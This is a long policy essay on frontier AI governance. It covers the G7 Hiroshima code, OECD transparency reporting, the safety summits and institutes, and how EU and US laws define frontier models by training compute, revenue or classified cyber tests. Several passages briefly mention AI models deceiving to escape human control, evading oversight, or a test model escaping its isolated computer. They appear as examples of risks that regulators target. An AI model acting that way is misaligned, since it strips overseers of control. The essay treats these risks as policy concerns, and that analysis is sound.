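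The G7 asked developers to attend to weapons, cyberattacks, self-copying models, bias and discrimination "as appropriate", and did not rank them. The first three are the kind of danger that Anderljung and colleagues had in mind, while bias and discrimination are closer to what their critics wanted governments to work on.

Actions three to five deal with openness. A developer should publish a report on every significant new release, including the results of its safety tests and what the system does badly. It should also tell other developers, governments and researchers about incidents and dangerous capabilities, and disclose its policies on risk and privacy. The sixth action deals with security. Developers should limit access to model weights and guard against theft by their own staff, especially for models that would be dangerous if stolen.

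Under the remaining five, developers should label AI-generated content, for instance with watermarks. They should fund research into reducing risks, build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and disease, support technical standards, and protect personal data and copyrighted work used in training.

Much of this has little to do with how capable a model is. A small image generator can produce a convincing fake, and its developer may have trained it on copyrighted photographs. The code lists good practices for the leading developers, and only part of it depends on the claim that their models are unusually dangerous. That may have helped seven governments with different worries agree on it.

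The G7 wrote in the code's strictest passage that organisations should not develop or deploy systems that pose substantial risks to safety, security or human rights. It did not define "substantial" or name anyone to decide which risks qualified. The leaders presented the code as guidance to follow while governments worked on more lasting rules, and they promised to develop ways to monitor whether organisations followed it.

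### How the OECD got the job

The G7 has no permanent staff and its chair changes every year, so another body has to run its long technical projects. The UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024) describes how the OECD took on this role. In March 2024, when Italy held the chair, G7 ministers meeting in Trento committed to monitoring the code, and their working group asked the OECD to find a method. OECD staff drafted a questionnaire with experts from companies, universities and civil society. Twenty organisations from 10 countries tested it between July and September, and the OECD reported the results to G7 members before revising the questionnaire. The scheme opened in February 2025.

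The politicians therefore decided that companies should account for themselves, and the OECD worked out what to ask them. This arrangement has kept the project going under four presidencies. It has also brought in governments outside the G7. Japan started a Friends Group of supportive countries in May 2024, and it had 66 members by March 2026, according to CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*. (CAIDP is the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group.)

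The OECD cannot require companies to report, and the G7 can change what it uses the reports for. In 2025, under Canada's presidency, G7 leaders launched a plan to speed up the adoption of AI and cited the Hiroshima Process as a way to build the trust this would need. CAIDP welcomed the first reports that year but told the leaders that voluntary commitments would not give people the legal clarity they need to protect their rights. It asked for enforceable laws based on the same principles.

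### What the first reports showed

Each organisation answers questions on seven themes, which together cover the code's 11 actions, and the OECD publishes the answers online. The OECD published the first reports in April 2025 and now counts 25 in the initial round (*Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*), although its analysis, *How are AI developers managing risks?*, covers 20.

The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the first to report, along with several Japanese telecoms and electronics companies, the Canadian telecoms company TELUS and a school, Fayston Preparatory. Meta, xAI and Amazon were not on the list, although Amazon had pledged to take part in the first round, according to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*.

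The OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI* reports that larger companies often focused on risks to society as a whole, such as large-scale misuse, while smaller ones wrote about problems in their own sector. Developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they add safeguards. A few organisations were looking into the security problems that a system with human-level general ability might bring. This is modest evidence for treating the leading developers separately, since they answered the same questions as other companies but described different dangers and precautions.

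How companies shared information also depended on their customers. Those that sell to the public often publish model cards, short documents on what a model can do and where it fails, while those that sell to other businesses tend to put such information in contracts that outsiders can't read. Disclosure about training data was patchy in both groups. Most organisations told users when they were dealing with AI, but only a few large companies were trying out watermarks or cryptographic signatures.

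Some participants found the exercise useful internally, because their engineers, lawyers and executives had to discuss who was responsible for what in order to fill in the form.

When the OECD (2025) presented these findings, it said that leading developers were taking significant steps to make their systems more robust and secure. The reports are weak evidence for that. The companies volunteered and described their own practices, and a listing on the OECD's site is not a certification. A single round of reports also can't show improvement. According to the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, participants strongly objected to any ranking of the reports because it would punish honesty and discourage others from taking part. The concern is reasonable, since a company that admits a weakness would look worse than one that leaves it out. But without some way to compare the answers, readers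 can learn which precautions exist but very little about which companies take them seriously.

The OECD noted that the reports were difficult to compare, partly because its definition of advanced AI was broad. Developers of frontier models had received the same questionnaire as small teams working on language models for one region.

### Version 2.0 and the smaller firms

On 28 May 2026 the OECD launched a simpler version of the framework. Participants had asked for clearer guidance and for questions suited to their role. Version 2.0 distinguishes between model developers, application developers and deployers, the organisations that put a finished system to use. It also adds questions on agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The OECD (2026) particularly emphasised small and medium-sized companies in its announcement, and in a press release it described the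 revision as extending the scheme "beyond large model developers".

More than 50 organisations pledged to report. They include OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI, as well as the Paris transport operator RATP, the fashion retailer Zalando and Fayston Preparatory School.

The separation by role matches the division of work Barrett and colleagues had recommended. Reports from the developer, the company that builds on the model and the employer that uses the product are better than a report from the developer alone for tracing how a fault travels from a base model into a product such as the hiring tool.

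But an organisation's role doesn't show how capable its AI is. Pyannote, whose software works out who is speaking in a recording, has pledged to report, and it develops models just as OpenAI does. If both report as model developers, a reader can't tell from that label that only one of them might have built something that helps with a bioweapon. So the widening does blur the category, because the scheme now takes in almost any organisation that builds or uses AI, although the title of the code it monitors still refers to advanced AI systems.

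This does little harm for now, because no duty depends on being in the scheme. It would matter if a government began to accept a Hiroshima report as evidence that a company had met the obligations of a frontier developer. The OECD's *Bridging frameworks* already shows where the framework and the EU's rules overlap and differ. The OECD could keep the wider membership and still identify frontier developers by asking model developers for a few facts about scale and capability and analysing the most capable models separately.

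By the end of 2026 the OECD had started to publish findings from the new reports by topic, first in *Inside AI risk management* and then in *Governing agentic AI*.

### Principles, incidents and a merger

The OECD's other work since 2023 also shows its preference for covering all AI. Its members revised the 2019 Principles in May 2024, and governments at the Seoul summit welcomed the update later that month in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Government, 2024). The revised Principles, like the originals, apply to every AI system, though some of the changes respond to the worries behind the frontier debate. Under the revised text, people should be able to override, repair or retire a system that risks causing undue harm or behaves in unwanted ways. The members also wrote more about misinformation and about use outside a system's intended purpose.

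In 2024, OECD experts also defined an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly harms people's health, critical infrastructure, human rights, property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such an incident. If a model under test got out of its isolated computer and staff stopped it before it damaged anything, that would be a hazard, and a country that collects only incident reports would miss it. Near misses like this are especially useful for learning about rare and severe dangers without waiting for actual harm.

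A year later the OECD proposed a common format for reporting incidents, in a paper cited in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications. Without common definitions, countries would count different things. If one counted every wrongful decision by a hiring program and another counted only physical injuries, their totals couldn't show whose AI is safer.

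The third change came in July 2024, when the members of the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI agreed to combine their work on AI under the partnership's name, with support from the OECD's secretariat. The partnership was a group of governments, founded in 2020 on the initiative of Canada and France, that commissioned practical projects from experts. The G7 had named it in the Hiroshima code as a partner in designing the monitoring. The agreement gave countries outside the OECD, such as India and Brazil, a place in the OECD's AI work, though China belongs to neither body.

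Two OECD committees approved the Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI in January 2026 (OECD, 2026). It applies to AI an approach the OECD had already used for other industries, in which a company looks for harm connected with its business and its suppliers and then acts on what it finds.

### What the leaders discussed at Évian

In May 2026 the G7's digital ministers, meeting in Paris, welcomed version 2.0. They also announced talks with the OECD and the network of testing bodies on making methods of assessing AI risk easier to compare, according to Digital Watch's *G7 digital and technology ministers agree on priorities on AI*. The G7 leaders met at Évian three weeks later, in June, and their texts did not mention the Hiroshima Process, as Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) point out in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

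The leaders were still interested in frontier AI. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and several other AI companies joined them for a working session, the first time such a group had done so. One reason for the interest was that a few days earlier, on 12 June, the US government had ordered Anthropic to suspend two of its frontier models, citing national security. Anthropic shut them down worldwide without notice. *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) describes how this made the other members worry about depending on American models. They wanted access to the best ones and alternatives of their own.

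The leaders agreed to share data, have AI models impartially evaluated and work towards common standards for assessing them. They also asked the G7's group of cyber experts to exchange more information in light of recent frontier models. An impartial evaluation would go further than the Hiroshima reports, because someone other than the developer would examine the model. Leaving the Hiroshima process out of the texts therefore looks more like a sign that the leaders found questionnaires irrelevant once a model could be switched off overnight than a retreat from the subject. This is evidence from only one summit, though, and the ministers who run the process had just endorsed it.

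The digital ministers met again online on 20 October. They discussed how to share information and respond quickly when attackers use advanced AI, and agreed to consider common ways to assess risk, according to Jiji Press' *G7 Ministers Vow Closer Cooperation on AI Safety*. The chair issued a statement on the safety of frontier AI, and the ministers could set up a high-level group of experts, the Japanese editor 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*. The G7 was again treating the most capable models separately, at least on this subject, five months after the OECD had opened its reporting scheme to everyone else.

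### Bletchley and the promise of testing

In 2023 the Bletchley governments set themselves the limited agenda of building a shared scientific understanding of frontier risks and developing their own policies in response. They wrote that developers of unusually powerful and potentially harmful systems have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but they didn't tell developers to do anything specific. Some of the 28 countries, which included China, India, Saudi Arabia and the United States, would probably not have agreed to a more demanding text.

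On the second day, a smaller group of ten countries and the EU, without China, went further and backed joint work with AI companies to test the next generation of models for dangers to national security, safety and society. The UK government (2023) listed Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI among the companies. Ministers told the UK Parliament that they had also launched the first AI safety institute and commissioned a scientific review from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The review later became the International AI Safety Report.

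By late April 2024, three of the four major developers that had agreed to testing before release had yet to give the British institute access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The institute had no legal power to require it. This is only early evidence, but it supports the 2023 argument's claim that companies won't take enough care voluntarily, or at least shows that they can easily put off a promise without a date.

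### What companies promised in Seoul

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies each agreed to publish a safety framework before the following summit, in France. They included the leading American developers, Mistral AI from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. More companies had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

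Under the commitments reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a company first sets a threshold at which a severe risk from its model would be intolerable without precautions. It explains how it chose the threshold and gives examples. It then assesses each model before release, and where appropriate during training, to see how close the model is to the threshold. If the model reaches it, the company adds safeguards and continues only if it judges that the remaining risk is below the threshold. If no safeguards are good enough, it must not develop or deploy the model.

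As written, this is stricter than anything in the G7 code, but the company sets the threshold, does the assessment and decides whether the safeguards have worked. The signatories agreed to take advice from trusted outsiders, including their home governments "as appropriate", and to explain any change in their approach publicly.

At the end of the Seoul summit, 27 countries and the EU, again without China, set out to develop shared risk thresholds before the French summit. Their examples of severe risk, as reported by the law firm Freshfields, include a model helping someone acquire a chemical or biological weapon and a model being able to evade human oversight. Their criteria for judging a model, quoted in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines*, covered its capabilities, its safeguards, the ways people might misuse it, the system around it and how many people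 it reaches. The list is sensible but does not amount to a threshold, and the French summit ended without a shared one.

Twelve companies published frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored them against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, the central promise of the Seoul text. Many used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure severity. Most wrote that they "may consider" pausing development or would act "as appropriate". Some weakened their commitments in later versions without clearly explaining why.

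These scores need some caution. Stelling and colleagues assessed what companies had written down, so a careful company with a vague document would score badly. The benchmark comes from a proposal whose lead author, Siméon Campos, also worked on the study, and it measures a young industry against others that have had decades of practice. A more telling figure, because it depends less on that comparison, is the 51% that a company would score if it copied its competitors' best existing practice on each criterion. That is almost three times the median of 18%, and most of the gap is hard to attribute to the state of the science because at least one company has already made each of those commitments.

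The commitments still had some value, because few developers had said publicly before Seoul what would make them stop developing or deploying a model. Outsiders can now cite a company's own framework when they challenge it, and notice if the company removes part of it.

### From safety institutes to a measurement network

An AI safety institute is a government body with the technical staff to test advanced models. It can look for dangerous capabilities, try to break a model's safeguards and advise ministers on what it finds. Britain set up the first, and countries including the United States, Japan and Singapore followed. In Seoul, ten governments and the EU agreed to link these bodies, and the resulting International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024.

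The institutes have good reason to work together, because two teams can give the same model the same test and get different results. One team may allow a single attempt at each problem and the other ten, or one may let the model use a web browser. A model may also refuse a harmful request in English but comply in another language. Members of the network have run joint tests to find such differences and agree on methods, so that a government with a small institute, or none, can use results from elsewhere.

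The network has since dropped "safety" and "institutes" from its name. It is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, the name the G7 ministers used in May 2026. Two founding members had already renamed their own institutes in 2025. Britain's became the AI Security Institute, with more emphasis on crime and national security, and America's became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

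The new name is partly political. By 2025 the American government associated "safety" with regulation it opposed, so having the word in the network's name would have been awkward for the country where most leading developers are based. Governments can also agree on how to run tests without agreeing on how much to regulate. Work on frontier models has continued. Tanner and colleagues report that in May 2026 CAISI announced agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, adding to its earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

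The name also describes a smaller ambition. A measurement can show that a model helps novices complete 40% more steps of a dangerous procedure, but not whether a company should release the model. The governments in Seoul had hoped to answer that question with shared thresholds. A network that only measures leaves the decision to each government, or to the developer where the law gives the government no say. These bodies may not even keep the job of measuring. In June 2026 President Trump created a voluntary scheme for early government access to frontier models and put the Treasury and two security agencies in charge. CAISI's parent agency, NIST, has only a consultative role, and it is unclear whether CAISI's tests will form part of the scheme.

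Tanner and colleagues summarise a July 2026 discussion among policy experts. Participants generally wanted independent evaluators in addition to the government institutes, and more data on how models behave in actual use. Several thought testing should be continuous, because models change after release.

### Paris, Delhi and Geneva

The summits moved away from their original focus on safety, which became one theme among several. France called its meeting in February 2025 the AI Action Summit and gave most of the programme to investment, jobs, energy use and AI in the public interest. The United States and the UK declined to sign the final declaration, and the British government, which had started the series, complained that the text did not deal adequately with national security. India hosted the AI Impact Summit in Delhi in February 2026, where development and wider access to the technology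 were major themes.

Countries had good reasons to want a wider agenda. A government with little computing power and no frontier developer has a more pressing interest in whether its farmers and hospitals can use AI than in how a Californian company tests its next model. The governments at Bletchley had already written of the need to help developing countries build AI capacity. The wider agenda also brought in more countries, and a summit on frontier risk attended only by countries that build frontier models could hardly claim to represent the others.

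As the summits broadened, they left less time for frontier AI. Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026), in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, accept the broader participation but want to protect the work on frontier AI from it. They propose two tracks of participation, with technical meetings alongside the main summit, and a lasting secretariat to replace each host's temporary arrangements. Each host currently chooses its own agenda, so a promise made at one summit can lapse when the next host has other interests, as happened to the promise of shared thresholds between the Seoul and Paris summits.

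Switzerland will hold the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to PCtipp's *Fabiola Gianotti wird KI-Delegierte des Bunderates für Geneva AI Summit 2027*. The motto is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and the two priorities are to use AI for prosperity and social progress and to develop it reliably and responsibly. Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the particle physics laboratory CERN, will lead the preparations. The budget is about 6 million Swiss francs, and the government will accept sponsorship provided sponsors get no undue influence over the event, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit*.

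Blick's *Genève recevra le plus grand sommet mondial sur l'IA en 2027* reports that the Swiss government, to save money, has decided against a meeting of heads of state and government at the 2027 Geneva summit. Their absence makes a new political bargain on frontier AI less likely. Officials and scientists could instead use the two days for the technical work that Velasco and colleagues want, if the Swiss put it on the programme. The series already has a host for 2028, so another government with its own priorities will take over any unfinished work.

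## Where the law draws the line: compute, capability, revenue

Companies that follow the Hiroshima code decide for themselves whether their systems are among the most advanced. But a law that imposes fines needs a test that a lawyer can apply to a particular model, preferably before the developer spends $100 million training it. Since 2023 most lawmakers have chosen training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). They have repeatedly set the threshold at 10^25 FLOP or at 10^26, which is ten times higher. American states have added a test of the developer's revenue, and in 2026 the US government turned to a secret test of how well a model can hack.

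### The American order of October 2023

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, defined "dual-use foundation models" in two ways, which LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* compares. The general definition covered models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed very well, or could easily be modified to perform very well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. The order's examples were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and escaping human control by deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards.

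Anderljung and colleagues had proposed something similar a few months earlier, and it is just as hard to apply to a model that doesn't exist yet. Biden therefore told the Commerce Department to work out technical conditions, and set a temporary rule until it did. Companies had to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as genomes, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower, presumably because a specialised biology model can be dangerous at a much smaller scale. Companies could calculate whether a model crossed the threshold, and this was the only test that applied to general-purpose models.

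President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), but its 10^26 threshold remained in use. California legislators had already put it into SB 1047, a 2024 bill, and then debated for months what other criteria to add. The version that the state senate passed in May also covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024, so that efficient later models would not escape regulation. The final version dropped this clause and required that the training also cost more than $100 million. Training at that scale already cost more than that, so the change made no immediate difference, but models would have fallen outside the law as computing got cheaper. The legislators' main concern had shifted from missing dangerous models to catching harmless ones. Governor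 Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

### The EU's presumption

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can become part of many other products. Such a model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act presumes a model has them if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it.

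The Act allows for the presumption to be wrong in either direction. A company whose model is above the threshold can argue that, exceptionally, the model poses no systemic risk because of its particular characteristics, and the Commission can accept or reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. To decide, it weighs the criteria in Annex XIII, including the number of parameters, the training data, benchmark results and the number of users. The Act presumes that a model has a large impact on the EU market once it has 10,000 registered business users there, a presumption that is relevant to the shared-faults argument.

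The policy researchers Toner and Fist, who ran workshops on the problem in the summer of 2023, had described two ways to build such a definition. Lawmakers could start with a narrow test and add criteria to cover more models, or start with a broad one and let companies qualify for exemptions. The EU did both, which makes its law harder to evade than the American order was, but a developer just below the 10^25 threshold can't be certain that the definition excludes it.

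Guidelines the Commission published in July 2025 also set a threshold for the earlier step, whether a model is general-purpose. A model will normally qualify if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The threshold is only indicative, so a model that exceeds it but can only transcribe speech does not count as general-purpose. Under the same guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

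The Act's compute threshold will match its definition less closely over time, because "the most advanced" models keep changing while the threshold stays at 10^25 floating-point operations unless the Commission uses its power to amend it. A model that led the field in 2024 may be ordinary by 2027 and still be presumed to meet the definition. Its developer could then argue for release from the extra duties, but would have to do so separately for each model.

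### California, New York and Illinois add revenue

California tried again in 2025 with SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed that September. The law defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning or other material changes by the developer. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. The law's heavier duties apply only to "large frontier developers", those that, together with their affiliates, had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

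New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in June 2025 with a different test, based on how much a developer had spent on computation. Governor Hochul signed it in December on the understanding that the legislature would bring it closer to California's law. The amended version, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also uses 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. Illinois's SB 315 adds a revenue test too.

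Revenue shows whether a company can afford lawyers and safety staff, but it is a poor measure of danger. A start-up can raise billions from investors and train a leading model before it has sold anything, and in California it would then have only the lighter duties of an ordinary frontier developer. High revenue alone does not bring a company under the law, because the company must also have trained a model above the compute threshold, so the revenue test can only shrink the class.

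### A classified threshold

The US government's current test has no published numerical threshold. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 as Executive Order 14409, directs security agencies and the Treasury in section 3 to develop a classified way of measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes the determination after consulting other officials. Taking part is voluntary, and the order expressly does not authorise a mandatory licence.

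This tests only one kind of capability, so a model that could help someone culture a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall outside it. Biden's general definition would have covered that model. The Congressional Research Service points out that the order itself doesn't define a covered frontier model, and that dangerous models could escape review if the agencies set the criteria too narrowly or if developers decline to take part.

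The agencies had 60 days. On 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the administration had finalised the framework in August without publishing it. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) said that outsiders still did not know which models it covers. Semafor's *View* cites a Politico report, based on unnamed sources, that the framework would apply only to American developers' top products and exempt cheaper software. If so, it would not cover a Chinese open-weight model with the same hacking capabilities, although anyone in America could download it.

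The case for some secrecy is reasonable. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, acknowledges that an adversary who knew exactly what the benchmark contained could work out which attacks the government can detect. But she adds that even a model's own developers may not learn the threshold unless they have security clearance. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, thinks the government could publish the threshold and still keep the tests secret. American export controls have worked this way for decades. They set public limits on encryption key length and processor speed, so exporters know when they need permission, while the methods of assessment stay classified.

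A secret line would do less harm if companies could ignore it in practice. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that they can't, since the government used export controls to take two Anthropic models off the market ten days after the order. The think tank is a political opponent of the administration, but the sequence of events isn't in dispute. The think tank also had to write its own description of a covered frontier model, and it used wording very close to the Bletchley declaration's, which doesn't mention hacking.

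### How to work out training compute

For the published thresholds, a lawyer needs only two facts about a typical language model and one formula:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training data. A token is a word or piece of a word. The six is the approximate number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. The computer performs roughly two operations per parameter to predict the next token, one multiplication and one addition. It then performs about four more to work backwards through the model and find how each parameter contributed to the error.

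In 2024, Meta released two Llama models, one with roughly 70 billion parameters and the other with roughly 405 billion, each trained on about 15 trillion tokens.

- 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24
- 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 3.6 × 10^25

Meta's own figure for the larger model was 3.8 × 10^25, on slightly more data, so the estimate is close.

| Test | 70 billion parameters | 405 billion parameters |
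|---|---|---|
| Commission guidelines, general-purpose model: 10^23 | Above | Above |
| EU AI Act, presumed systemic risk: 10^25 | Below | Above |
| US order of 2023 (revoked): 10^26 | Below | Below |
| California and New York: 10^26 | Below | Below |
| US order of 2026: classified cyber test | Unknown | Unknown |

The larger model is therefore presumed to carry systemic risk in Europe but is not a frontier model in California, regardless of its developer's revenue. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens reaches the European threshold at about 111 billion parameters and the Californian one at about 1.1 trillion.

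For models that use only some of their parameters at a time, the formula counts only the active ones. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, of which about 37 billion are active for any one token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the estimate is 3.3 × 10^24 operations, about half the figure for Meta's 70-billion-parameter model and a third of the European threshold. A month later DeepSeek used V3 to build R1, which came close to OpenAI's best reasoning model of the time on mathematics and coding tests. On that estimate, such a model would have the extra duties only if the Commission designated it.

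### Why lawmakers chose compute

Compute has practical advantages that no other test quite matches. For a given type of model, more training compute generally brings greater ability. A developer can estimate the amount before training starts, so it knows whether the law will apply, and an auditor can check the figure afterwards. Toner and Fist add that a high threshold leaves out small firms, because they can't afford the largest training runs. Parameters and data are as easy to count, but they track performance less closely, as DeepSeek-V3 shows.

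No evidence has ever tied a particular threshold to danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan observe that nothing in the research suggests a model becomes especially likely to cause a catastrophe at 10^26 operations. Most supporters of SB 1047 agreed, and defended the number as a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4. Laws often use such proxies. A speed limit is useful even though driving at 31 miles an hour isn't distinctly more dangerous than driving at 30. But compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and either relationship can weaken without anyone noticing.

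Developers also have a reason to weaken these thresholds. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and Toner and Fist note that many people responded by splitting large sums into smaller ones. An AI company could likewise look for a way of counting that leaves it just under the threshold.

### What the count leaves out

When lawmakers first proposed thresholds, about 99% of a model's compute went into pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. By mid-2025, observers put the share of later stages, such as reinforcement learning, at 10 to 20%. A model pretrained with 9 × 10^24 operations stays below the EU's threshold if later stages make up 1% of its total compute, but exceeds it if they make up 20%, which brings the total to about 1.1 × 10^25.

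SB 53 and the EU's rules both count the later stages, which settles that problem, but Ball and Ramakrishnan list others. Training runs often fail and restart from a saved copy, and it's unclear whether the repeated work should count twice. If a model goes on learning after its release, every use of it might count as training. The hardest case is a developer that uses a covered model to discover a more efficient design, then uses that design to train a new model below the threshold. Lawmakers can answer these questions, but American states might answer them differently, so a model could be covered in one state and not in another.

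Distillation avoids the compute count more directly. A developer trains a smaller model to imitate the answers of a larger one, the teacher. The smaller model gains much of the teacher's skill without repeating its training. Under the EU Act, the computation used to generate the training data counts, but it is small. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a 405-billion-parameter teacher that writes 100 billion tokens uses about 8 × 10^22 operations, roughly 1/450 of what its own training took. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 had a clause that would have covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computation cost more than $5 million.

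None of the thresholds counts the computation a customer uses to run a finished model. In September 2024, the month of the SB 1047 veto, OpenAI released o1, which works through a problem at length before it answers. It was much better than other leading models at mathematics and coding, and it improves further when users give it more time to work on a problem. People disagree about whether o1 would have met the bill's definition, but Ball and Ramakrishnan are almost certain that the smaller o1-mini would not have, although it beat many frontier models at coding. They also ask whether a few hundred small models working together are less dangerous than a single large one.

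### Gains made outside the model

Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) turn these scattered complaints into a general argument in *Position*, a paper dated the same day as Trump's order. They use the term "non-model gain" for an improvement that doesn't come from training a better base model, and describe three kinds already in use.

Inference gains come from using more computation at run time. With one such technique, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters performed as well as OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini. By the formula above, a model of that size would need more than 400 trillion tokens of training data to reach the European threshold. DeepSeek-V3.2 outscored Google's Gemini 3, generally the better model, on several prominent benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens at run time.

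A systems gain comes from the software around the model, such as tools, elaborate instructions or several copies of the model that divide up the work. Google's Big Sleep combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger, and became the first system of this kind to find a "zero-day", a security flaw that the software's maker didn't know about. Building such a system costs little compared with training a model, and once someone publishes the method, anyone can copy it.

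An asset gain comes from something the developer doesn't have, such as classified data on pathogens or undisclosed software flaws, which a government could combine with an ordinary commercial model. Earlier research found that specialised data can improve performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute. A gain that large would put the 70-billion-parameter model far beyond every threshold in the table, at least on the tasks the data concerned. But outsiders can't measure what a secret dataset would add, so they can only guess at the size of the gain in practice.

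The best objection, which Goemans and colleagues raise themselves, is that the base model still limits what all this can achieve. Big Sleep and most other well-known examples used models at or near the frontier. The Qwen result is also less impressive than it sounds, because o3-mini was a small model and no longer near the top. Goemans and colleagues reply that the best performance may still depend on the best model, but the level that ordinary people can reach keeps rising, so more of them can do something dangerous. This seems right, and it means that compute thresholds may be more useful for finding where a capability first appears than where it is a year later.

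Nine of the paper's eleven authors work at Google DeepMind, which would benefit if lawmakers moved some responsibility from those who train models to those who build on them. But the paper proposes adding to the rules on models, not dropping them. Under its proposal, when a system is far more capable than the model inside it, such as a specialised coding agent, the company that built the system would do some of the testing.

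### Testing for capability instead

The obvious alternative is to test models for dangerous abilities, as Trump's order does for hacking. The main drawback is that tests come late. A developer can calculate compute before training starts, but it can only test a model that exists, and dangerous abilities may emerge during training, when they are hardest to assess. A law that applies only after a bad test result can't govern how the company trained the model or protected it from theft before then.

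Tests also miss abilities that users bring out later, and improvements outside the model itself make this worse. Goemans and colleagues say that developers increasingly ask what a person with given resources could get out of a model in a given time, instead of looking for its absolute limit. That question is easier to answer, but a legislature would have to choose the person, the budget and the deadline, and each choice would change which models the law covers.

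Ball and Ramakrishnan further object that even with perfect tests, a law that applies once a company finds a dangerous capability gives the company a reason not to look. Discouraging developers from looking would be a serious mistake, because for now the public depends on them for most of what it knows about these capabilities. The EU's approach reduces the problem because compute already brings most of the relevant developers under the law, whatever their tests show. The American scheme reduces it only if the government does its own testing and companies allow it.

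For these reasons, capability tests seem more useful for deciding what a covered developer must do than for deciding who is covered. De Mooy reaches a similar view starting from compute, which she calls "a screen, not a definition of risk." She would keep some public screen to tell developers that they are up for review. The government would then look at dangerous capabilities, later changes to the model, whether its weights are open and how many people use it. She reports that a pending federal bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, again uses the 10^26 compute threshold.

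Someone also has to keep the threshold up to date. In America, agencies can change a regulation far more quickly than Congress can change a statute, but companies can challenge a regulation more easily in court. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* warns that this route has become riskier for agencies, because courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law and expect clear authority from Congress for decisions of major importance. A legislature that wants a threshold updated should therefore say so explicitly, as the EU's did.

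### Following the money

In sample wording for their developer-based rules, Ball and Ramakrishnan define a "covered frontier developer" as anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research towards broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Legislators could change the sum or count only spending on computing.

Generalist lawmakers find companies' budgets easier to understand than their models. Regulating companies rather than models also covers dangers that don't come from any single model. A developer might fail to protect a valuable training method and let a foreign government steal it. It might use a powerful unreleased model to trade on financial markets. Or it might have a skilled autonomous agent that knows nothing about pathogens and a much weaker model that knows about them, and let the two work together.

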